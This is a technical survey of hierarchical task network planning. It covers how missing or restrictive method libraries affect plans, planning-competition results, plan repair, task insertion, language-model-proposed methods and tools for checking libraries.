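The present library makes the company's route 48 km longer than free planning would. The missing method accounts for 40 km of this and the restriction for only 8 km. The route would also be 8 km longer if the company let a classical planner search freely but rejected any plan that used the short cut. If every road except the short cut were closed, even a complete library would produce no plan, and the company would presumably accept that.

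Researchers can measure the effect of gaps in the method library by removing methods. The capability lost to the restriction itself is harder to measure because it depends on which plans people would refuse, and benchmark problems seldom specify this.

### What hand-written knowledge gains

A library can make a planner much more capable on problems its methods cover. SHOP2 and TLPlan each solved about 99% of the problems in the 2002 competition. Nau and colleagues report that even TALplanner, which skipped the numeric domains, solved several hundred more problems than the fully automated planners, which were given only the actions. The three were also generally much faster than most of the automated planners, probably because they rarely had to backtrack.

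All three planners used knowledge that experts wrote by hand for each domain. The results therefore show the value of that knowledge, not the value of restricting a planner to methods. TLPlan, which used prohibitions instead of methods, did almost as well.

Each of the three planners sometimes found significantly better or worse plans than the other two. If SHOP2's methods had excluded many good plans, TLPlan should have beaten it regularly. But specialists wrote SHOP2's libraries for these domains, so they probably had fewer gaps than an ordinary organisation's libraries would.

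### Looking for the cheapest plan in the library

In most of the 2002 problems, the planner had to keep some quantity low, such as fuel use or time. If the best choice is obvious, the author can build it into the methods. To save fuel in the aircraft domain, for example, the planner should always use the slower speed. Saving time is harder, because the faster speed uses more fuel and may force a stop to refuel. In such cases Nau and colleagues used the "sort-by" rule to put the most promising option first. This doesn't guarantee the best plan, but they were satisfied with the results even on the largest problems.

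SHOP2 can also search for the lowest-cost plan by branch and bound, which keeps the best plan found so far and abandons any partial plan that already costs at least as much. Nau and colleagues did not use this option in any official trial. In their tests, it finished in an acceptable time only on the smallest problems when run without a time limit, and it never reduced costs significantly across a whole problem set when run with one. One reason they give is that they had already spent "a great deal of effort" on the methods, so the first plan was often optimal or close to it.

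The action costs were also hard to set. If two passengers can board at the same time, only the first boarding adds its duration to the plan. If refuelling can happen during boarding, it adds only max(0, refuelling time − boarding time). The author has to work out the added time for each action that can overlap with others.

Branch and bound searches only the plans that the methods can produce. In the delivery example, it would compare different ways of making two trips and return an 80 km plan as the shortest.

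### Removing methods on purpose

Shivashankar, Alford and colleagues, in *The GoDeL Planning System* (2013), measured what happens as a planner loses methods. GoDeL can continue without a suitable method, so its performance gets worse gradually instead of ending in failure. They tested it with a complete set of methods, a moderate set and a low one, in three domains:

- **Logistics** has packages that travel by truck within cities and by air between them. The complete set has three methods: for delivery within a city, between cities and between airports. The moderate set lacks the method for delivery between cities, and the low set has only the method for delivery within a city.
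- **Blocks world** is about stacking blocks in a required arrangement. The sets have three methods, two and one.
- **Depots** combines transport with stacking. The complete set has five methods, the moderate set has no transport knowledge, and the low set has a single stacking method.

The planner had 30 minutes per problem. Without other guidance, it tried possible actions one after another, which Shivashankar and colleagues call action chaining.

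| Domain | Methods | Average share of plan from action chaining | Largest problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics | Complete | 0% | 60 packages |
| Logistics | Moderate | 0% | 60 packages |
| Logistics | Low | 66% | 55 packages |
| Blocks world | Complete | 9% | 100 blocks |
| Blocks world | Moderate | 48% | 100 blocks |
| Blocks world | Low | 59% | 90 blocks |
| Depots | Complete | 8% | 80 packages |
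| Depots | Moderate | 59% | 72 packages |
| Depots | Low | 75% | 32 packages |

In Logistics, removing one method made almost no difference. GoDeL derived from the problem that the package had to pass through certain airports, and it had methods for each leg. Removing the airport method as well made planning nearly ten times slower and the plans nearly twice as long. In Blocks world, planning with the low method set also took much longer, but the plans were about the same length.

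LAMA, a leading classical planner that uses no methods, solved small problems very quickly but could not solve Logistics problems with more than 40 packages or Depots problems with more than 16. In Depots, five methods let GoDeL handle five times as many packages as LAMA.

A planner that must follow its methods loses more capability from missing methods than these figures show. With only the method for delivery within a city, SHOP2 could not send any package to another city, however small the problem. But the figures may also exaggerate the loss, because GoDeL falls back on fairly simple action chaining, which often had trouble recovering from a bad choice. A better fallback would probably have needed less help from methods.

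Which method is missing also matters. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues removed one method at a time in three domains and found that ChatHTN could sometimes still produce a plan from the remaining methods, without querying ChatGPT. In the later tests reported in *Online Learning of HTN Methods for integrated LLM-HTN Planning*, the planner had the most difficulty when the highest-level methods were missing, and its learning procedure could not replace them.

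### The work of writing methods

SHOP2 needs a separate set of methods written for every domain. The numeric version of the aircraft domain has only five real actions: boarding, leaving the aircraft, refuelling and flying at either of two speeds. The library that Nau and colleagues print for it adds 13 methods, five axioms and four bookkeeping actions. The competition had four versions of this domain, and the team wrote a description for each.

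Much of this work went into finding high-quality plans quickly. GoDeL's complete set for Logistics has only three methods, so an author who wants only workable plans in a simple domain may need only a few methods.

Researchers regard writing method libraries as a serious obstacle. Shivashankar, Kuter and colleagues wrote in 2012 that models with this kind of planning knowledge typically take a lot of human effort to create. *Learning HTNs from Visual Demonstration with Vision-Language Models* (La, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) still describes building them by hand as difficult and dependent on domain expertise.

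Software can do some of the tuning. Magnaguagno, Meneguzzi and de Silva (2022) say in *HyperTensioN and Total-order Forward Decomposition optimizations* that the quality of the methods greatly affects a planner's speed and its plans. Their planner, HyperTensioN, rewrites a library before planning. If no earlier step in a method could make an action's precondition true, the program also checks that precondition at the start of the method. In the closed-road example, the planner would detect the closure before reserving the truck. The program also removes methods that can never apply to the problem. Neither change adds missing procedures, so someone still has to supply them.

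Other programs learn methods from examples, so the expert's work becomes choosing the examples. *Curriculum-Guided Acquisition of Hierarchical Task Knowledge from LLM-Generated Experience* (2026) compares two approaches. In one, an expert supplies a small set of problems and tasks from which the program can derive all the methods. In the other, a language model solves very small problems and the program learns methods from its solutions.

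### Search time when the methods are there

Even with a complete library, a planner has to find the right combination of methods, and in theory this can be harder than planning without methods. Polynomial memory is enough for STRIPS planning without variables but not for HTN planning in general. Lauer and colleagues proved that it is enough for HTN planning if the methods leave all their subtasks unordered, though such methods restrict the planner less.

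The hierarchical tracks of the 2020 and 2023 planning competitions show how much the choice of method library matters. In the 2002 competition, each team wrote its own methods. Höller and colleagues argued that every planner in the new track must use the same library, because otherwise the results would measure "the ingenuity of the modeller". The planners would also be solving different problems, since each library would allow different plans.

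HyperTensioN won the totally ordered track in 2020. It tries methods depth first, with no estimate of how much work remains. Behnke, in *Block Compression and Invariant Pruning for SAT-based Totally-Ordered HTN Planning* (2021), compared it with other planners on the competition's 892 problems. One of them was a version of PANDA that turns the remaining work into a classical planning problem to estimate how far it is from a solution. The two planners did well in very different domains:

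| Domain | Problems | Solved by HyperTensioN | Solved by PANDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minecraft (regular) | 59 | 58 | 43 |
| Childsnack | 30 | 30 | 23 |
| Blocks world with several arms | 74 | 8 | 72 |
| Freecell | 60 | 0 | 18 |
| All 24 domains | 892 | 572 | 710 |

HyperTensioN solved 482 problems within one second, which suited the competition's speed-based scoring. It had solved 562 after 52 seconds and solved only ten more after that. Its failures in Freecell cannot all be due to missing methods, because PANDA solved 18 of those problems with the same library. But no planner in Behnke's comparison solved more than 19 of the 60 Freecell problems.

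By 2023, planners with good estimates were ahead. PandaDealer, which builds on PANDA, won all three totally ordered tracks of that year's competition. Taitler, Alford and colleagues (2024) calculate in *The 2023 International Planning Competition* that choosing the best planner for each domain would have solved 590 problems, 45 more than PandaDealer alone. Two of the three partially ordered tracks went to programs that first fixed the order of the tasks and returned to the original problem if that left no solution. Fixing the order excludes some plans the library allows, but it evidently made the rest easier to find.

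The 2023 competition also had tracks for plan quality. *Proceedings of the Hierarchical Task Network (HTN) Track* (2023) defines a plan's length as its number of actions, and the optimal tracks accepted only the shortest plans that the supplied methods allowed. A planner could therefore win without finding anything like the shared delivery trip.

Language models can now write the estimates that guide the search. Meneguzzi, Buchweitz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, gave nine models the methods and actions of a domain and asked for a program that estimates how many actions are still needed. Such an estimate is called a heuristic. They tested each program on the domain's smallest problem and kept the best one from each model. The full test had 180 totally ordered problems in seven domains, with 30 minutes for each:

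| Source of the estimate | Planner | Problems solved (of 180) |
|---|---|---|
| Landmarks, facts or tasks that every solution must include | PYTRICH | 130 |
| Cheapest way to break down each remaining task | PYTRICH | 132 |
| Language models, with the model and search procedure fixed in advance for each domain | PYTRICH | 143 |
| Best language-model result for each problem, chosen afterwards | PYTRICH | 155 |
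| Classical version of the remaining problem | PANDA | 153 |

The result of 155 is an upper limit, because nobody would know in advance which program to choose. The fixed choice solved 11 more problems than the better of PYTRICH's two standard estimates, but 10 fewer than PANDA. Only 482 of the 928 generated programs solved at least one problem, and most of the others failed because they misused the planner's interface.

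The language models helped most where the remaining work depends heavily on the current state. In Barman, a drink-mixing domain, the planner typically examined about a fiftieth as many possibilities with the best generated programs as with the better standard estimate. In Towers, at most one method applies in any state, so the planner has no choices for an estimate to guide. Even so, no planner solved more than 15 of the 20 Towers problems, presumably because the plans become very long.

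PANDA left 27 of the 180 problems unsolved, although it had all the methods. Meneguzzi and colleagues say estimates for HTN planning are still less informative than those for classical planning. Höller (2026), in *Learning Heuristic Functions for HTN Planning*, trained estimates that work while the methods still contain variables. His planner was competitive with others that keep the variables during search, but planners that replace them with specific objects before searching solved more problems.

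Neither the competitions nor these tests compare HTN planners with a classical planner that is not restricted to the methods. They therefore measure how long planners take to find a plan within a library, but not how much time an organisation would save by giving up the library. GoDeL's results suggest that the organisation might well lose time on large problems if it did so.

PYTRICH uses a generated estimate only to decide what to try first, so the estimate does not weaken the restriction. A bad estimate can slow the search or change which allowed plan the planner returns, but it cannot add a plan that the methods exclude.

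## What planners do when no approved method applies

When SHOP2 has no more methods to try, it reports failure and people have to take over. Other planners continue by recombining approved methods after an unexpected event, adding actions that no method lists, or, most recently, using a language model to write the missing method. These planners complete more tasks than one that stops, but they give the owner of a reviewed library weaker guarantees.

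### Stopping and reporting failure

If the planner stops whenever no approved method applies, every plan carried out still follows approved methods, but the work doesn't get done. SHOP2 also doesn't report why it failed. It may have failed because nobody wrote a method for the case, because the author excluded the case on purpose, or because someone entered the wrong location for a truck.

*Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (Rizzo, Muñoz-Avila and Aha, 2026) describes an agent that controls simulated vehicles, such as a boat that collects tsunami survivors. If its methods give no plan for the current goal, the agent stays idle but keeps monitoring the situation until changes make a plan possible or it can take up another goal. The designers also wrote the methods for choosing goals, so the boat can switch only to goals they foresaw, such as returning to base when it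 is full or searching for people whom waves have washed overboard. When something goes wrong, the agent records which precondition was false or which expected effect did not occur, which gives anyone investigating the failure a starting point.

Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026), in *R-HTN*, measured what stopping can cost. In each run, five simulated drones had to reach assigned places on a grid with ten danger zones, which could disappear and reappear elsewhere. Some drones ignored the zones. Others gave up their goal if the next move would enter one, and others took a different move instead. The figures are averages over 100 runs at each of 11 rates of zone movement:

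| When the next move leads into a danger zone | Goals reached (of 5) | Violations per run |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 2 to 3 | 4 to 6 |
| Stop | 2 to 2.5 | 0 |
| Choose the safe move that ends nearest the destination | 4 to 4.5 | 0 |

Drones that stopped achieved about two-fifths fewer goals than drones that went around the danger zones. They achieved only slightly fewer than drones that flew straight through, because each move in a danger zone used 20 of a drone's 38 energy points. The stopped drones might have achieved some of the missed goals if a person had quickly given them new orders.

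The detours came from a repair procedure that the researchers wrote for this domain, not from the methods. The program checked each detour only against the rule about danger zones. It looked just one move ahead, which was enough on a map where a drone always had a way around. The researchers note that an agent unable to retrace its steps would have to look further ahead.

Stopping is less safe once execution has begun. A robot that closes the loading bay for maintenance and then finds that it cannot continue will leave the bay closed. SHOP2 avoids this problem during planning because it has not executed any actions yet, but a complete plan can still fail halfway through if the world changes.

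### Repairing a plan with the same methods

When something unexpected happens, the planner can look for a new way to finish using only the library. Whether the new plan is still fully approved depends on what counts as a valid repair. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (Zaidins, Goldman and colleagues, 2025) proves that three programs for totally ordered methods use three different definitions of a valid repair.

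*Rewrite* turns the repair into a new planning problem, in which the plan must begin with exactly the actions already executed. It adds the unexpected change to the effects of the last of these actions. The methods must be able to produce the whole sequence, including the actions already executed.

*SHOPFixer* records which steps depend on which facts. When an unexpected change makes a later action or method impossible, it breaks down a task in the affected part of the decomposition tree again, starting from the current state. It cannot undo actions already executed, but those actions do not have to fit the new method.

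*IPyHOPPER* also replaces part of the tree, beginning with the task that produced the failed action and moving up the tree if that doesn't work. It then simulates the rest of the plan and repairs any further failures.

Suppose a library has two methods for maintaining the loading bay:

```
maintain the bay  →  close the bay, replace the motor, reopen the bay
maintain the bay  →  call a contractor
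```

The robot closes the bay and then discovers that the spare motor is broken. SHOPFixer and IPyHOPPER can treat the maintenance task as failed and restart it with the second method. The full sequence is then "close the bay, call a contractor", and the bay stays closed because the reopening step belonged to the abandoned attempt. Rewrite rejects this repair because no method produces that sequence, but the bay is still closed and nobody has called the contractor. To get a good outcome, the library's author would have to write a method for this case, such as closing the bay, reopening it and then calling the contractor.

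Rewrite can also find repairs that the other two programs miss, because it can count completed actions as part of a different method. Suppose a traveller can afford only one train ticket, which is valid on both the express and the slow train, and the method for each train begins with buying it. If the railway cancels the express after the purchase, Rewrite can count the purchase as the first step of the slow-train method. The other two programs would start the journey again by trying to buy a second ticket, which the traveller can't afford, so they would find no repair.

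SHOPFixer and IPyHOPPER treat method preconditions differently. Suppose a fault closes the bay before the robot begins shipping an order, and only the shipping method, not any of its three actions, requires the bay to be open. SHOPFixer detects that the method's precondition is now false. IPyHOPPER checks preconditions when it chooses a new method, but for the methods it keeps, it checks only whether the actions are still possible. They are, so the robot ships the order through the closed bay. If the fault occurred after loading, SHOPFixer would not detect it either, because the shipping method's precondition has to hold only before the method's first action.

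Zaidins and colleagues tested the programs on three domains from the planning competitions. In Satellite, spacecraft point instruments at targets and take images; in Rovers, vehicles collect data and send it to a lander; and in Openstacks, a factory makes products to fill orders. They generated an initial plan for each of 70 problems, then ran each problem 50 times with one random disturbance, such as a camera losing its calibration or a rover losing a sample. Each program had 300 seconds per run.

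| Domain | Runs | SHOPFixer succeeded | IPyHOPPER succeeded | Rewrite succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 60% to 85%, depending on the problem |
| Rovers | 1,000 | 973 | 925 | 902 |
| Openstacks | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,455 | 1,500 |

In every Satellite run it failed, Rewrite proved that no repair met its stricter definition. In one of these runs, a satellite has calibrated an instrument and turned it toward its target when the instrument loses its calibration. The other two programs calibrate it again, but Rewrite cannot, because the methods always put an observation between two calibrations. A proof that no such repair exists counts as a failure in the table, but it is useful to someone who wants every step to follow the library.

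Rewrite did well in Openstacks partly because the researchers had added an action for resetting an order. Without that action, many disturbances would have left no way to recover. The researchers note that domain authors typically don't write with recovery in mind. A library intended for strict repair therefore needs methods for recovering from disturbances as well as methods for normal work.

Rewrite was also the slowest program, since it replans everything from the start. Its slowness may be partly due to the implementation, because the researchers had to write their own version when no working one was available, and the designers of the approach had not yet tried to make it fast. IPyHOPPER was generally fastest on small problems, while SHOPFixer performed better on large ones.

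With Rewrite, the library still allows the complete sequence of actions. The other two take their replacement steps from approved methods, but the complete sequence may contain the beginning of one procedure and all of another. A derivation check on that sequence would detect this. Repair also doesn't necessarily keep most of an approved plan. *Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (2026), which applies IPyHOPPER's approach to travel itineraries, points out that reusing the plan's structure does not guarantee the fewest changes.

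### Inserting actions that no method lists

Repair is no help if the methods never contained the necessary step. With *task insertion*, the planner still breaks tasks down with methods, but it may then add other actions between the resulting steps. Geier and Bercher defined this form of planning in 2011. Pantůčková and Barták, who found no earlier program that implemented it, illustrate it with a truck and two methods:

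```
deliver to l3  →  load at l1, unload at l3
deliver to l3  →  load at l2, unload at l3
```

The truck is at l1 and the package is at l2. The first method fails because there is nothing to load at l1, and the second fails because the truck is in the wrong place. An ordinary HTN planner would stop here, since neither method mentions driving. If the planner may insert drives from l1 to l2 and from l2 to l3, it can complete the second method:

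```
drive from l1 to l2      (inserted)
load at l2
drive from l2 to l3      (inserted)
unload at l3
```

The program first uses the methods to generate a list of actions, without checking whether they are possible. It then gives the list to a classical planner, which may add actions but must keep the original ones in order. To enforce the order, the program makes each listed action produce a token that the next one requires. If the classical planner cannot complete the list, the program generates another. A second version of the program fills each gap as soon as it finds one.

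Pantůčková and Barták had to create their own test problems because the standard ones don't need insertion. They removed the route-finding steps from the methods of a transport domain and tested 36 problems, whose shortest plans had between 8 and 564 actions. Both versions found plans of the same length, and most of the actions in those plans were for route-finding. In the second domain, the methods were pizza recipes that left out fetching the ingredients. The version that fills each gap separately made a separate trip for each ingredient, while the other often carried several at once. The gap-by-gap version was faster on five of the ten pizza problems. But it can fail to find a plan when one exists, for example by using up something early that a later step needs.

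Unrestricted insertion removes much of the control that a method library provides. The plan must still contain every step that the methods require, but it may also contain any other steps, so a reviewer could not assume that every step was approved.

Insertion loosens the restriction so much that it changes whether a program can always tell if an HTN problem has a plan. Without insertion, no program can do this for every problem. Geier and Bercher proved that with insertion a program can, once particular objects have replaced all the variables. In *Tight Bounds for HTN Planning with Task Insertion*, Alford, Bercher and Aha later worked out how much computation this takes. Xiao, Herzig and colleagues explain in *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with Task Insertion and State Constraints* that the planner never needs to apply a method recursively, because it can leave out the loop and insert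 the actions the loop would have produced. A program could therefore always check, in principle, whether a library allows a plan that breaks a rule, but it would often find one, since the planner could simply insert the forbidden action.

Pantůčková and Barták offer a much more restrictive option, in which the domain author lists the actions that the planner may insert. In the truck example, these are the two drives. Every loading and unloading action must still come from a method, so the planner cannot pick up a package that nobody asked it to move. If the list is empty, the planner is an ordinary HTN planner.

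Listing an action approves it at any point in any plan where its preconditions hold. If the delivery company lists driving without further conditions, the planner may send a truck through the pedestrian area that every method avoids. To prevent this, the author would have to exclude that road in the driving action or list only particular roads. A reviewer also has to consider what each listed action could undo. The company lists driving so that the planner can insert it between loading and unloading, but closing the bay after loading and before dispatch would cause the same trouble as before.

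Inserting actions also changes when method preconditions must hold. If an extra action at the start of a method checks the precondition, an inserted action can come between that check and the method's first real action, even when the methods are totally ordered. Pantůčková and Barták therefore attach the precondition to the first real action, which preserves SHOP2's stricter rule.

A check in the middle of a procedure can fail in a similar way. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a robot that must always keep 10% of its battery for emergencies. Its method is to clean the floor and then the table, and cleaning the floor takes a full battery. If the method's writer adds a check between the two steps that the battery is above 10%, the planner can insert "charge" before the check, and the plan passes even though the battery has already run down. Xiao and colleagues propose constraints that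 must hold in every state between two tasks, under which the problem correctly has no solution.

Insertion also depends on stating the conditions that the plan must meet. The original delivery library has no unloading step, and if no condition requires the package to be at l3 at the end, a planner with insertion will bring it home in the truck, as SHOP2 does. In a similar example from Xiao and colleagues, the only method for going to the centre of Melbourne is to fly to the airport. Their planner adds a taxi ride because the task includes the condition that the traveller ends up in the centre. Inserted steps can also show what a method lacks, and *Refining HTN Methods via Task Insertion with Preferences* (2019) uses them to improve incomplete methods.

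### Marking what the library covers

An author can tell the planner which conditions the methods fully cover, instead of listing actions. Kambhampati and colleagues proposed this in 1998 for domains where experts have written procedures for only some of the work. Marking a condition, such as being in San Francisco, as fully covered means that the methods can produce every desirable plan for achieving it. For unmarked conditions, the planner may also use actions that belong to no method.

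Their planner works backwards from the condition it needs to achieve. In the travel domain, six steps can achieve being in San Francisco: the general travel task, going by bus, going by train, getting out of a bus, getting out of a train, and hitch-hiking. The planner ignores any step that appears inside a larger task with the same result. Going by bus is part of travelling, and getting out of the bus is part of going by bus, so only travelling and hitch-hiking remain. If the domain's author has marked the condition, the planner uses only the travel task and its methods. Otherwise it may also hitch-hike, though it should try the methods first.

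Even without the mark, the traveller cannot ride the bus without a ticket, because getting out of the bus counts as part of the bus procedure. Only actions outside all approved procedures become freely available, so actions inside one keep some protection. By contrast, a planner with unrestricted task insertion could add a bus ride without a ticket anywhere in the plan.

Sometimes this rule would make the planner do too much. If a collector wants only a train ticket, the rule taken literally would require a whole train journey, because buying the ticket is a step in it. Kambhampati and colleagues therefore have the author list the main results of each compound task, and the planner uses a task only to achieve those. The main result of going by train is being somewhere else, so the collector can buy a ticket without making the journey. The author has to choose these lists carefully, because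 they also determine which steps the planner may use outside their procedures.

A gap in a method library may be either a prohibition or an oversight. The marks help because an author who marks a condition is saying that a gap there is a prohibition. If the mark is wrong, the planner misses a useful plan. If the author forgets a mark, the planner can do things the author would have refused, so someone worried mainly about harm might prefer the opposite default, which allows free planning only where a mark permits it. The author can also mark the whole domain as covered, which brings back the strict restriction.

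### Asking a language model for the missing method

The planner in *ChatHTN* searches for no missing steps itself and asks ChatGPT to propose them. Suppose it has to move a package between cities. It has methods for the overall task and for the truck journeys, but none for the flight:

1. The planner breaks the delivery down into a truck journey, a flight and a second truck journey, and plans the first of these as usual.
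2. When it finds no method for the flight, it sends ChatGPT the task's preconditions and intended result, the current state and the available actions, and asks for a list of steps.
3. In a second request, it asks ChatGPT to match those steps to the names of actions in the domain.
4. The planner adds the actions to its task list and checks each one's preconditions when its turn comes.
5. It checks whether the package is now at the destination airport. If so, it continues with the second truck journey, and if not, it goes back.

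Muñoz-Avila and colleagues introduced the check in the last step after ChatGPT's suggestions interacted badly with their own methods. It is a *verifier task*, an action that changes nothing and whose preconditions are the intended result of the task before it. If that result is missing, the verifier task cannot be carried out. Every plan that ChatHTN returns therefore achieves the stated result of each compound task, however bad ChatGPT's suggestions were.

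The researchers tested ChatHTN on one problem in each of three domains: package delivery, a household robot, and search and rescue. They removed either one method or all the methods for a single task, and allowed up to five attempts because ChatGPT's answers vary. ChatHTN found a plan in all of these tests, usually on the first attempt. The top-level delivery task was the hardest, taking four attempts with all its methods removed and five with only one removed. When the researchers made the problems unsolvable, ChatGPT still proposed steps, but ChatHTN rejected them. The tests used GPT-4 Turbo, an old model, so a current one would probably need fewer attempts.

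A better model would not change what the verifier tasks establish. They show that a plan is *correct*, in the sense that it produces the results somebody wrote down. They do not show that it is *approved*, in the sense that somebody accepted the way it produces them. A plan can be either one without the other:

| Plan | Achieves the stated result | Follows approved methods |
|---|---|---|
| Take the bus to San Francisco with a ticket | Yes | Yes |
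| Hitch-hike to San Francisco | Yes | No |
| Drive a package to l3 and home again without unloading it | No | Yes |

The difference matters most when the library's author meant the planner to fail. In the procedure Muñoz-Avila and colleagues published, ChatHTN queries ChatGPT whenever its methods have not led to a plan, whatever the reason. Suppose the bay is closed and the only shipping method requires it to be open. SHOP2 would report failure, as the author intended. ChatHTN would query ChatGPT for a way to ship the order, and ChatGPT could return loading, dispatching and handing over the paperwork. If none of these actions has a precondition and the stated result is only that the order has been shipped, the plan passes every check.

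A method's precondition therefore no longer works as a prohibition, though an action's precondition still does, because the planner tests it regardless of where the action came from. An organisation using ChatHTN would have to move its important restrictions from the methods into the actions or the stated results, and so write the rules that a method library was supposed to make unnecessary. It could also let the planner query the language model only for certain tasks, much as an author can limit which actions the planner may insert.

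### Keeping the methods that the model wrote

ChatHTN forgets each answer after using it, so the planner may have to ask again when it rescues the next survivor or moves the next package. *Online Learning of HTN Methods for integrated LLM-HTN Planning* turns a successful answer into a method. Suppose ChatGPT's plan for rescuing Maria from a place called Zulu is to fly a drone there from the safe haven, pick her up, fly back and drop her off. The program works backwards through the four actions to find out what must be true at the start. For each action it computes:

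*needed before = (needed after − what the action makes true) ∪ the action's preconditions*

The program works backward from the goal, which is for Maria to be at the safe haven. Dropping her off achieves this, but requires the drone to be there with her on board. The flight back gets the drone there and requires it to start at Zulu. Picking Maria up gets her on board and requires her to be at Zulu too. After tracing back through the first flight, the program finds roughly that the drone must start at the safe haven and Maria must be at Zulu. It then replaces Maria, Zulu and the drone with variables, so the resulting method can rescue any survivor from any place that meets these conditions.

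The computed conditions guarantee that the actions will be possible and that the task will achieve its stated result, but an expert may have included a condition for other reasons. For example, one of the hand-written search-and-rescue methods requires a record of the weather at a place before the drone scans it. If that method were missing, the program would recover the weather condition only if one of the actions had it as a precondition. The program would also miss a safety margin or legal requirement that was not a precondition of any action.

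The program stores the new method as soon as the verifier task succeeds, without human approval. The planner can then use that one accepted answer in many plans with different objects. The new method looks like any other in a decomposition tree, so a reviewer would not know that a language model wrote it unless the planner recorded its origin. Checking the plan's derivation against the original library would show that the method was added.

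To test the program, the researchers removed one method at a time from two domains and ran ten random problems three times each. Learning consistently reduced the number of calls to ChatGPT, and the planner solved at least as many problems as it did without learning. Fewer calls mean fewer chances of a wrong answer. They also save time, since each call takes several seconds, while applying a method takes a few hundred nanoseconds. The researchers deleted the learned methods after every problem, so the experiment does not show how a library would behave after months of additions.

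A later version, ChatHTN+, can start with no methods at all, and its language model may propose compound tasks as well as actions. *Curriculum-Guided Acquisition of Hierarchical Task Knowledge from LLM-Generated Experience* compares learning while solving the target problems with learning beforehand from small practice problems. When ChatHTN+ learned while solving the target problems, it failed on the medium and large ones in two of four domains. The model sometimes broke a task down in a way that was valid by itself but made a later task impossible. The planner could not identify which answer had caused the failure, so it backtracked one step at a time, requesting new answers until it reached its limit of 30 requests.

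When the planner practiced before the tests, it learned most of the methods it needed and called the language model only for the remaining cases. When an expert chose the practice problems, the planner made no calls during the tests. Learning in advance could also give people time to read the new methods before the planner uses them. If those methods cover the work, the planner's owner can disconnect the language model and go back to a planner that stops when no approved method applies.

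## How a method library is reviewed and corrected

People who review new methods before a planner uses them can overlook mistakes, so researchers have built tools to help. Chien's *Knowledge Acquisition, Validation, and Maintenance in a Planning System* describes an early set that his team at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory built for the Multimission VICAR Planner (MVP), which entered routine use in May 1994. MVP wrote scripts for processing pictures from spacecraft such as Voyager and Galileo. It broke a request down with methods, then used classical planning to fill in the lower-level steps.

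### Finding what the library cannot do

In Chien's experience, a mistake in the library caused the planner either to return a wrong plan or to find no plan for a problem that an expert considered solvable. Wrong plans were easier to debug, because the expert could point to a missing or misplaced step and ask why it mattered. When the planner found no plan, the expert had nothing to point to, so the team built its tools mainly for that case.

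*Static analysis* checks the methods for gaps before the planner is used on real problems. The team described each class of problems that MVP should handle, including which goals a user could request together. The navigation class had seven goals, which gives at most 127 combinations, some of which the description ruled out. The tool then applied the methods to every permitted combination and checked that it broke down completely into tasks that the second stage could handle.

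A fast version of this check looked only at names and ignored objects. In the delivery library, it would detect a missing method for returning a truck or a misspelled task name. It would miss the error in Nau and colleagues' figure, which has the truck returning from the wrong place, because the task name is correct. A full version also tracked the objects, but it needed so much computation that it suited only occasional batch runs.

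*Completion analysis* starts from a problem that the planner has failed to solve. The planner tries again, but this time it may assume that one or two goals are already achieved. If it succeeds when it assumes a particular goal, the mistake is probably in the part of the library that deals with that goal. Suppose the delivery library has no method for returning a truck, so every delivery fails. Letting the planner assume one task at a time gives these results:

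| Task the planner may assume done | Result |
|---|---|
| Dispatch t1 to l1 | No plan |
| Load p1 onto t1 | No plan |
| Move t1 from l1 to l3 | No plan |
| Return t1 | Plan found |

The reviewer now knows to look at the methods for returning a truck. If the planner had succeeded by assuming either of two tasks, the problem would more likely be a conflict between them.

Chien describes a real case that took five runs. In the first, MVP could complete the plan if it assumed one of the user's goals. The user knew which action should have achieved that goal, so in the next run the planner could assume one of that action's preconditions. The user kept working backwards until the planner assumed a fact about latitude and longitude whose second argument should have been a file name but wasn't. This mistake was in the actions, but the tool works much the same way for methods. Its main drawback is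 that assumptions greatly enlarge the search, so users had to limit which goals the planner could assume.

During one week of development, an expert raised 22 issues with the library. The team randomly chose 11 to fix with the tools and fixed the other 11 without them. Fixes took 21 minutes on average with the tools and 42 minutes without. The tools applied to seven of the first 11 issues, and those took an average of 10 minutes each. The team thought the tools would have helped with six issues in the other group, which took 43 minutes each. This was a small test by the people who built the tools, and the library was modest in size, with between 4 and 24 relevant actions for each class of problems. Still, chance alone is unlikely to explain a fourfold difference on the suitable issues.

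Both tools look for plans that the library should allow but doesn't, and neither would flag a library that allows too much. The five "achieve" methods for getting to San Francisco would easily pass static analysis because they can handle any request.

MVP also distinguished deliberate gaps in its library from accidental ones. Before planning, it compared each request with the descriptions of the problem classes and rejected any that did not fit. A user who disagreed could file a bug report. If MVP accepted a request but found no plan, this counted as a mistake in the library, and MVP automatically filed a report with the goals, the initial state and the image files. Users had to report wrong plans themselves. The team also held back some problems while writing the library and later used them to test it.

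### Checking that a method does what its task promises

Compound tasks normally have no effects of their own, but if the author writes down preconditions and effects for a task, a tool can compare them with each of its methods before the planner uses it. *More than a Name?* (Bercher, Höller and colleagues, 2016) surveyed the rules proposed for this comparison, which it calls *legality criteria*. In its example, the task is to move an object, and the effects are that the object is at the new place and no longer at the old one. The method is to pick the object up and put it down, and those two actions together have both effects.

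The weakest criterion is *downward compatibility*. For each declared effect, some step in the method must have that effect, and for each declared precondition, some step must need it. Suppose the delivery library's declared effect for transporting a package is that the package is at its destination. The printed method fails the test because none of its steps puts the package at l3. The reviewer would find the missing unloading step without running the planner.

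A bad method can still satisfy downward compatibility, which requires only that some step achieve the declared effect. If the truck unloads the package at l3, loads it again and drives it home, the method passes because one step did put the package at l3. Yang's criterion rejects this method because a later step undoes the declared effect. A criterion based on work by Biundo and Schattenberg also rejects it, because the declared effects must hold after the last step, whatever order the steps take.

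These stricter criteria can miss a mistake inside a compound subtask because they cover only the effects its author declared. Suppose the method for returning a truck picks up any package it finds before driving home, but the author declared only that the truck ends up at home. A transport method that unloads the package and then returns the truck would pass, even though the truck would bring the package back. Marthi and colleagues account for such hidden effects, but only for totally ordered methods. The criteria also apply to one method at a time, so they don't show whether another task might move the package in the meantime.

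The rule about preconditions would help in Oates's warehouse. If the author declares that sending an order requires an open bay, the method fails even the weakest criterion, because neither loading nor dispatching requires an open bay. The author would then have to decide whether the condition was unnecessary or belonged on the shipping actions too, where it would rule out every unsafe plan.

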